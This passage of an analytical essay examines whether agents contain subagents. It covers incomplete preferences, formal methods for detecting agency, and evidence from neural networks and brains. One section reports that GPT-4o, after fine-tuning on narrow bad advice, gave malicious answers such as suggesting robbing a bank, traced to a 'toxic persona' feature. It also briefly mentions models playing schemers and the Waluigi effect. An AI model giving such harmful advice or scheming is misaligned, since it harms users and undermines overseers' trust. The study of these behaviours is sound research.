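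Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument. It assumes that the members agree on how likely each offer is, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The second assumption is odd for a person but reasonable for a system if evolution or a designer fixed its preferences beforehand.

Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding exploitation. He agrees, for example, that no argument will get the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy with each other. A committee that never signs contracts may therefore still describe some organisms well, even if it describes very capable agents badly.

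### Avoiding losses without a complete ranking

Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that a veto is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's essay, he adds that an agent that knows which offers are coming can also rule out any plan with a worse outcome than another available plan.

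The table compares three rules on two sequences of offers, using John and David's shared preferences:

| Rule | Has pepperoni, can swap to anchovy and then mushroom | Has mushroom, can swap to anchovy and then pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random when there is no preference | May end with mushroom | May keep mushroom |
| Keep what you have unless every member agrees | Keeps pepperoni | Keeps mushroom |
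| Plan ahead and rule out inferior plans | Ends with pepperoni or anchovy | Ends with anchovy or pepperoni |

Mushroom is a bad result in both sequences because pepperoni was available. Only the planner always avoids that result, and it does so without ranking anchovy against anything new. The planner differs from the 2019 committee, though, because it may end the second sequence with anchovy. John likes anchovy less than the mushroom they started with, so on the committee he would have vetoed the first swap.

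Petersen (2023) proves a general version of this result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows his planning rule never knowingly chooses a plan worse than another available one, even when it is unsure what will happen. So incomplete preferences do not always lead to avoidable losses.

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that a planner can attach probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting gambles. He also questioned how much an advance commitment helps an agent that cannot plan. Suppose the agent must choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, choosing the album would lead to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, so taking the egg is a mistake. The other half of the time, the reverse is true. If the agent takes the egg with probability p, its chance of making a mistake is:

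½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

Committing to one option changes p, but it reduces the chance of a mistake only if one situation is more common than the other.

The remaining dispute is over whether a planner gradually comes to act as if its preferences were complete. Wentworth thinks the problem just moves to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. Petersen answers that no complete ranking predicts what the agent might choose from different menus. An agent offered mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizza may take pepperoni or anchovy, which fits a ranking that puts those two level. If a slightly better anchovy pizza replaces the mushroom, an agent with that ranking would always take the better anchovy, but this agent may still take pepperoni.

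Petersen also proves that the agent retains some of this freedom even when unforeseen options keep appearing. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank options within a group but not across groups, it always remains free to choose between the best options in different groups. John and David's pizzas do not divide in this way, because cheese is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, which are not comparable with each other.

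Thornley and Petersen seem right that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still has force for systems that cannot plan and whose preferences were selected in advance by something else, which could include many living things. It is not settled whether a capable planner in a rich environment would keep visible gaps in its preferences. The question matters to Thornley because he proposes, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), building AI agents that lack any preference about when they are shut down. In an answer to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, Wentworth treats the full theorem connecting capable agents with utility maximisation as not yet found.

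Philosophers disagree about the underlying principles as well. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) addresses a narrower puzzle, in which someone hides the egg in one box and the album in another at random, then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, and the left box also has the dollar, so the paper's principle requires people to prefer it. A rival principle permits them to have no preference, because they could not rank the boxes' contents even if they knew which box held the egg.

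### Several committees for the same choices

Even if a system's preferences stay incomplete, we cannot tell from its choices who is on the committee. In the two lists for the original four pizzas, each member likes both toppings. In Wentworth's own illustration, one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The two committees accept and refuse exactly the same swaps. Adding a third member who rates the two single-topping pizzas equally would not change either committee's decisions.

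These committees do make different predictions about what would happen if someone silenced the member who blocks the swap from mushroom to pepperoni:

| Offer after silencing that member | Both members like both toppings | Each member cares about one topping |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pepperoni | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both toppings for pepperoni alone | Refuses | Accepts |

Such an experiment could show which committee fits better, but not that the silenced part was an agent. A component that only checked whether the new pizza had mushrooms would also produce the results in the right-hand column. To count as a subagent, the part would also have to pass a test for agency, for example by finding another way to get mushrooms when the usual one was blocked.

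Treating the members as parts is even less plausible when choices involve uncertainty. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that if you drop completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a convex set of expected utilities can represent the resulting preferences. A convex set contains every weighted average of any two of its members, so a set with more than one member has infinitely many, and nobody would expect to find infinitely many agents in a brain. Lucius Bushnaq points out more generally that no theorem in decision theory requires a system to represent its preferences explicitly.

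Wentworth conjectures that evolution rarely produces committee-like behaviour without a committee-like structure. He argues that most changes to an arbitrary mechanism would introduce loops into its preferences, which waste resources, whereas changes to the members of a committee would not. The conjecture is plausible for complicated preferences but less so for simple ones, since a rule such as "keep what you have unless the new one is better in every respect" also avoids loops and needs no members with preferences of their own.

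Better measurements of choices would not show whether an agent has subagents. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show how aggregate data can sometimes reveal that some people in a population have incomplete preferences, and apply their methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio. But a person with incomplete preferences may or may not have subagents. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that larger language models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility. These models could still have subagents, because a committee that has signed Wentworth and Lorell's contract would also satisfy the axioms.

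Wentworth proposes a test in which an AI takes a scan of a human connectome, the map of all the connections in a brain, and calculates the preferences it contains. The AI might find one optimiser with one utility function, or several optimisers that pursue different things and negotiate with each other. He suspects that neither picture is complete but would bet that the second is much closer to the truth.

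The wiring alone could not decide this bet. Researchers would also need to know how the cells behave, and to have a method for finding candidate agents that doesn't assume the answer. They would then have to intervene on the signals between the candidates. If two subagents normally reach agreement by negotiating, blocking their communication should bring back the vetoes, so that the person starts refusing certain swaps in both directions. Disrupting a single optimiser that weighs two goals might make its choices worse or more erratic, but there is no reason to expect that pattern of refusals.

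## Finding agents inside a larger system

To find subagents in a brain or a trained network, researchers need a method that doesn't assume where the subagents are. Proposed methods use four kinds of evidence: how a system responds when the effects of its actions change, how well goals predict its behaviour, where its boundaries lie, and whether its output can be split into components.

Two thermostats are in the same room, and the heater runs only when both call for heat. At each reading the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, whatever happened before. Both thermostats call for heat when the room is cold, and neither does when it is warm. The room is comfortable if the heater runs when the room is cold and stays off when the room is warm. This system might contain two agents, one or none.

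### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their method starts with a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its causes. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore leads to the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10%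 of the time, that probability falls to 0.3, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left.

The algorithm finds which mechanisms respond to which by comparing experiments in which one mechanism changes and the others stay fixed. Further experiments identify decisions and goals. If the mouse's choice stops affecting where it goes, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the cheese's location, so the choice must be a decision made for its effects. The mouse also stops responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that its position was only a means to getting the cheese. The algorithm outputs a diagram that labels the decisions and goals and assigns them to agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that experimenters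 can set each mechanism as they like.

An experimenter could test whether a thermostat is an agent by replacing the heater with a cooler. A thermostat already on the wall would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room, so it is not an agent. But engineers who knew about the change would have designed the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the finished policy is frozen, but training would have produced a different one if actions had different effects. *E. coli* is probably similar. If someone reversed the link between its receptors and its motors, a single cell would probably keep moving away from food, and only mutation and selection would correct the mistake.

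With two thermostats, the number of agents the algorithm finds also depends on which variables the diagram includes. Suppose each thermostat has its own engineer, who readjusts it after every change. If the engineers prefer different temperatures, and the diagram has a separate variable for each engineer's satisfaction, the algorithm finds two agents. If the diagram stops at the room's temperature, the algorithm labels the temperature as a goal of both thermostats and finds only one agent. It also finds only one if the engineers share a single comfort rating. Kenton and colleagues report the same error for a human and a robot with a shared goal.

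Sometimes a system seems to be both one agent and several. An actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds two agents in it, an actor that pursues high predictions from the critic and a critic that pursues accuracy. Neither pursues the reward itself, but the program as a whole seems to. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram with one reward-seeking agent, but did not prove that this simplification was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) justifies it using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The paper also uses its framework to measure how far different voting rules turn a group of voters into a collective agent.

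Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable is trivially an agent if its utility function is constant, since all actions are then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The thermostats without their engineers fail this test both separately and as a pair, because no change to the heater changes either thermostat's rule.

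### Comparing explanations of behaviour

An observer who cannot intervene can still check whether goals explain a system's behaviour better than mechanical rules do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a probability. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If the two kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, then:

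P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the recorded actions, averaged over a list of possible goals. M_d is the same average over a list of mechanical rules. Each goal and rule has a prior weight, so a far-fetched goal can have very little effect on the average.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The mechanical rules chose a move based on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of M_d and M_g for each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

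| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.9 for the straight path to the magenta balloon means that the path was about 900 times as probable under the goals as under the mechanical rules. The triangle that changed goals counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed for such changes. Without that allowance, its score as an agent was 92.1, worse than its score as a device.

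The verdicts depend on both lists. Orseau and colleagues did not list avoiding walls as a goal, and adding it might have made the wall-following triangle look more like an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, a goal cannot describe them more briefly than listing them would.

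MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n)]

π_β(action | situation) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action)

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a policy π_β predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. This policy is the most random one that achieves a given level of success, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives its actions an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one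 that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding something is no more likely to be an accident than pursuing it.

The researchers tried the measure on a simulated walker in a windy grid with a cliff. The walker's score for the true reward was 2.4 when 10% of its moves were random and 0.2 when half were. In a second experiment, the walker followed the best policy while the researchers widened the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. But when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the walker's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 35, because the walker always headed for the nearest part of the goal and so looked like a walker with a narrower goal.

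The score depends heavily on which variables are considered as possible goals. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions, so measuring how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Scores can also change greatly if a different first move leads a system into different situations.

MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' method for depending on which variables someone labels as mechanisms. Without those labels, the method finds no agent in the mouse example. Their own score does not need these labels, but they acknowledge that it may take interventions to distinguish a true goal from one that happens to fit the observed behaviour.

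The next table shows both predictive measures applied to the thermostats, assuming that comfort is the only goal on the list and that the observer has seen ten cold readings and ten warm ones.

| What counts as the system | Goal-directedness (maximum possible) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A thermostat that controls the heater alone | 0.69 (0.69) | 85% |
| One of the two thermostats | 0.35 (0.69) | 1% |
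| The two thermostats' signals together | 0.84 (1.39) | 6% |
| Whether the heater is on | 0.69 (0.69) | 85% |

Adding a second thermostat halves the first one's score, even though the first behaves exactly as before. When the room is warm, the second thermostat keeps the heater off regardless of what the first one does, so the goal of keeping the room comfortable no longer predicts the first one's signal. Backup systems are common in cells, brains and neural networks, and these measures will tend to underrate the components of such systems.

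The two measures give different results for the thermostats' signals taken together. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing, and the goal predicts the signals much better. Orseau and colleagues compare it with mechanical rules, and a simple rule such as "both call for heat when it is cold" predicts the signals better than the goal does.

Several papers try to improve on purely behavioural tests. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency. It proposes a necessary condition for agency based on how a system processes information, which would also apply to systems inside larger ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines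 internal representations as well as behaviour, since a capable system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal.

*Artificial Empathy* (2026) also relies on behaviour, but it uses a trained agent instead of a list of possible goals. A part of the environment counts as an agent if variations on the trained agent's own dynamics can predict it. This method may miss agents that work very differently from the trained one.

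### Looking for boundaries

In all these methods except *Artificial Empathy*, someone has to decide which variables might belong to an agent. Boundary methods try to find the agent's edges in the data. They use the Markov blanket, which is a set of variables b that separates an inside z from an outside s:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. In a diagram of causes and effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For the first thermostat's signal, these are its temperature reading, the heater and the second thermostat's signal. The second signal belongs to the blanket because the thermostats share a heater. If the first thermostat is calling for heat and the heater is off, the second cannot be calling.

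*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for Markov blankets in unlabelled data. The input is a recording of many small parts as they move or change. The algorithm labels each part as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment, and fits simple rules for how these groups affect one another. Under these rules, the inside and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. A part's label can change over time, so the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse even though it keeps burning new material.

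Beck and Ramstead's algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell, a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging balls) and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. Of these, only the cell is a plausible agent. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else". *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) treats the surface of a cup as a blanket, and notes that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, without guidance about what that blanket should mean.

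Some critics think researchers have made too much of these boundaries. According to *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to one such critique, Bruineberg and colleagues accuse researchers of confusing Judea Pearl's statistical tool for inference with the real boundary of a thing, as in Karl Friston's free-energy principle. The reply argues that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the free-energy principle to model things without taking it literally.

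Supporters of the principle also hold that blankets are extremely common. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that essentially all physical systems have them, although they are rare or hard to construct in small systems with few dimensions. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) makes the same case against Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems have no blanket. It also points to "soft blankets", which are not fully sealed and may suit things like candle flames. If blankets are this common, that helps a theory that aims to cover every object, but having a blanket is then almost no evidence of being an agent.

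In the example, each thermostat has a blanket, and so do the pair of thermostats, the heater and the room. An algorithm that starts by grouping variables with similar behaviour would probably treat the thermostats as one object, because their signals are always identical. It would have no basis for separating them until their signals differed.

### Splitting an output into components

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, start with the probabilities that a network gives to its possible outputs, such as the next word. They define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome's utility for that agent is the logarithm of the probability it gives the outcome. Several agents combine into one by logarithmic pooling:

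P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This suits neural networks because many of them add up scores for each output and then convert the totals into probabilities, which has the same effect as pooling. A member gains from joining the pool if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own:

gain of member i = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

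With only two possible outcomes, no member can gain without another losing. Suppose one thermostat gives "heat" a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%. With equal weights, the pool gives it 79%. The second thermostat gains 0.08, but the first loses 0.25 because the pool is less likely to choose "heat" than it is. The pool's probability always lies between those of its members, so the member whose probability is furthest from 50% loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that a pool that simply averages the probabilities cannot benefit some members without hurting others, however many outcomes there are.

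Every member can gain when there are three or more outcomes and the pooling is logarithmic. Suppose the heater can be off, low or high, and both thermostats give "low" a probability of 70%. The first gives "high" 29.9% and "off" 0.1%, and the second swaps those two figures. Because each gives almost no probability to the other's second most likely outcome, the pool gives "low" 95%, and both gain 0.09. But some sets of members cannot all gain under any weights, and a member that gains may have subagents that lose.

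Unanimous gain is weak evidence of cooperation. The thermostats gain because the pool is more decisive, and either would gain much more (0.26) without a partner by choosing "low" every time. Treating log probability as utility also confuses predicting an outcome with wanting it, since a weather forecaster who is confident of rain may still hope for sun.

A more serious problem for detecting subagents is that one can split any distribution into any number of different components, as Lee and colleagues prove. Such a split may reveal little about the system's real parts, as the thermostats show. If they call for heat independently, with probabilities of 90% and 60%, the heater runs with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. Pooling 90% and 13% with equal weights also gives 54%, as does pooling 60% and 48%. Neither pair matches the real thermostats, because the wiring multiplies their probabilities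 instead of pooling them.

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get the opposite behaviour from it. They prove that if a friendly component's weight increases enough while the overall output barely changes, the weight of at least one opposed component must also increase. They describe this as a result about mathematical components, which need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model.

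To tie a component to a real part of a network, researchers would first need to find activations whose contribution to the output scores matches βᵢ ln Pᵢ, up to a constant, across many inputs. They could then remove that contribution and check whether the output becomes proportional to P(o) / Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ, as the theory predicts. Success would show that the component is real, but showing that it is an agent would require a separate test.

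### Which verdict to trust

The methods give very different answers for the two thermostats:

| Method | Each thermostat | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thermostats only | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Causal, with their engineers | An agent, if the engineers' preferences are separate variables | One agent, if they are not |
| Agent or device | Almost certainly a device | Probably an agent, judged by the heater |
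| Goal-directedness | Half the maximum | The maximum, judged by the heater |
| Markov blanket | Has a boundary | Has a boundary |
| Pooled components | Need not be a component | Any number of components |

In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats calling something an agent as a choice of model, which different fields make for different purposes, so he would expect this kind of disagreement. When a slime mould finds the shortest route through a maze, a control theorist sees a feedback system with minimal agency, a developmental biologist sees clear pursuit of a goal, and a cognitive scientist might deny that it is an agent at all. Hallgren argues that each of their models captures something useful.

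However, some of the disagreement about the thermostats is factual. If someone turns the heater into a cooler, the comfort explanation predicts that the thermostats will start calling in warm rooms instead of cold ones. The mechanical explanation correctly predicts no change. The 85% probability that the pair is an agent came from readings that could not distinguish between these predictions, so the experimental result should take precedence over it.

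In a trained network, too, boundaries and components can suggest where to look, but a candidate should count as a subagent only if it adapts when its outputs start to have different effects. To check this, researchers would have to let the network keep learning, or test whether it can adapt to new information without further training. To distinguish two subagents from one, they could change the goal that one part serves while holding that part's own rule fixed. If a second part changes its behaviour to suit the new goal, both parts serve that goal. They could still be two agents with a shared goal, which Kenton and colleagues' algorithm cannot yet distinguish from a single agent.

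## Evidence for subagents in networks, brains and genomes

Anyone can redraw the boundaries inside a system. One could describe a network with three layers as one agent or as three agents that pass messages, and its training and behaviour would be the same either way. For "subagent" to be a claim that evidence could refute, a part should have to meet three conditions:

- It has its own information, meaning internal states that guide its output and that the rest of the system lacks.
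- It has its own goal. Its output adapts to serve some end when circumstances change, and that end can conflict with what the rest of the system pursues.
- It has a separable effect. Altering the part changes behaviour in the direction its goal predicts and leaves the other parts working.

A car's brakes meet only the last condition. Requiring possible conflict excludes teams whose members always want the same thing. That may be too strict, but without conflict it is hard to tell a team from one well-organised agent.

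### A network with two destinations

The best-known early candidate for subagents in a trained network is a maze-solver with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, and a formula that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Even after controlling for walking distance, the network was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, such as cheese just behind a wall.

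In a layer halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were most active at the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the network to the matching spot, but this worked less well for spots far from the path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

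Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but editing them changes where the network acts as if the cheese is, which is information about the target rather than a different goal. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the network seek cheese much less, often as though it had not seen any, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner increased corner-seeking, while subtracting it did nothing. The two successful edits also worked when applied together, which is some evidence that the two tendencies are separable.

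A single policy that turns towards cheese when the cheese looks close, and otherwise goes up and to the right, would explain all this. Mini and colleagues did not test whether either tendency would adapt so that the network still reached the same destination after a change, such as swapping the left and right controls and continuing training.

### Personas in language models

Language models can play many characters, and researchers can now adjust these from the inside. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the "persona vector" for a trait such as flattery:

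v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Adding a multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also monitor how closely the activations align with v. In one project, researchers made ten such vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

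Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that one such direction has a very broad effect. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

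To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and decreasing it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models. They kept the steering weak enough that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Further training on 200 good examples removed the misbehaviour from a model trained on insecure code.

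This is strong evidence of a separable effect. However, the feature has no information of its own, since the misbehaving model draws on everything GPT-4o learned about banks and fraud. The experiments also don't show that the malicious answers serve a particular goal. A simpler description is that the model has a setting, which narrow training changed and a little more training restored.

A persona might still be an agent in another sense, because goals may predict a model's behaviour very well while it consistently plays a schemer. But that agent would be the whole model in one of its modes, not a part of it. To look for an agent that is only part of the model, an experimenter could increase the feature slightly during ordinary work and check whether many small, harmless-looking choices add up to one result that the user didn't ask for.

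### A debate in one voice

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, claim that several perspectives operate together in models trained to reason at length before answering. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to their ordinary counterparts. A language model then judged the written reasoning. When solutions were matched by problem and length, the share in which the model asked and answered its own questions was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart. In one chemistry solution, the judge identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker.

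In transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, the judge attributed 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not measure how often the judge makes the error that matters most here, which is splitting one person's thinking aloud into several voices.

Their intervention is more impressive. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. On 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, strengthening this feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Random conversational features also helped, but only by about 4 percentage points more than random features of other kinds.

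Part of the improvement may come from "Oh!" making the model stop and check its work, since steering added about six checks per solution. Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar strategies, so other causes may contribute, but they need not involve several agents. All the perspectives read the same text and use the same weights, and training rewards them for the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that *simulates* a social exchange, and a single writer can produce such text without containing a separate agent for each speaker.

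### Habit and planning

To explain why heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, many neuroscientists propose two controllers, a habitual one that relies on stored values and a planning one that relies on a model. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* gives a formula for combining them:

Q(action) = w × Q_plan(action) + (1 − w) × Q_habit(action)

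The weight w increases when the planner's predictions have recently been more reliable. Suppose the habit still gives pressing a value of 0.2 and the planner gives it −0.2. If w is 0.7, the total is −0.08 and the rat should stop. If w is 0.3, the total is 0.08 and it should keep pressing.

Human brain scans fit this scheme. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* links surprise about what happens next to the insula and the upper lateral prefrontal cortex, and surprise about reward to the ventral striatum. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, activity in a lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both controllers, most closely that of whichever was more reliable at the time. One would expect this pattern from an arbiter, but the evidence is only correlational.

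Lesions give causal evidence. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged one of two neighbouring areas in rats' prefrontal cortex. Damage to one area made rats act habitually even after brief training, and damage to the other kept them sensitive to the food's value even after long training. Other changes in strategy can be harder to interpret. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* describes monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum that relied more on where an option was than on which picture it showed. The monkeys may have defaulted to the strategy that took less effort, even though arbitration between the strategies still worked normally.

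The two controllers have different information and separable effects, but they don't have different goals. Both estimate how much reward the same animal will get, and their estimates differ when the habit's is out of date. Similarly, a commuter who consults both memory and a map is using two sources of information to reach one destination.

### One valuation or several

A brain with subagents should contain parts that value different things. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned people as they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Areas associated with reward were more active when one payment was available immediately, while lateral prefrontal areas were active for every choice. The team inferred that an impatient system competes with a patient one.

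Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this in 2007 when they found that activity in the supposedly impatient areas tracked how much each person valued a payment, including payments that were weeks or months away. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People chose immediate payments more often, but their ratings of how attractive the payments were did not change. This suggests that the area helps people act on a valuation rather than producing a competing one.

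The dispute continues. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* says the brain has multiple valuation systems, but it means the habitual and planning controllers, which differ in method. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute values in a common currency at all, and may instead learn directly what to do. If they are right, failing to find a single valuation would not be evidence for several.

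### Split brains

The separated hemispheres of split-brain patients are stronger candidates for subagents. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left one usually controls speech. If the word "hot" appears in the left visual field and "dog" in the right, a patient may say "dog" while the left hand draws a fire, but patients do not combine the words and report a hot dog.

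*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of its fibres at the back. In one test, researchers touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the spot on the same hand or the matching spot on the other hand. Guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time.

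| Patient | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|
| BT (partial cut) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

When TJ held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, although she could use that hand to show, without error, where it had been touched. BT showed no disconnection in any test, including tests of touch and language, which the researchers had expected the remaining fibres not to support. He had almost six years to recover before his first test, while the others had six months to three years, so recovery time may explain part of the difference.

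After the corpus callosum is completely cut, each hemisphere has its own information and a separable effect on behaviour. Evidence of separate goals is rarer. In 1977 Joseph LeDoux and colleagues described a patient, P.S., whose right hemisphere could spell out answers with letter tiles. When they asked what job he wanted, he said "draftsman", but his left hand spelled "automobile race". This is a single case, and most patients have no lasting conflict of this kind.

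Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that split-brain patients with complete cuts could respond to objects on either side with either hand, suggesting that control of action remains unified. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity. They suggest Pinto's patients may have used cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from movements the other starts. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that some brain networks still span both hemispheres after a complete cut, probably through deeper structures that still connect them. *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers on different sides of the debate, concludes that the evidence cannot yet show whether such patients have one consciousness or two, and that the answer may lie in between.

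None of this shows that an intact brain contains two agents. The cut deprives each hemisphere of the other's information, and BT's centimetre of fibres seems to have been enough to prevent this loss. Looking for negotiating subagents by blocking the signals between them has the same problem, because the block itself might create the separate agents.

### One learner per need

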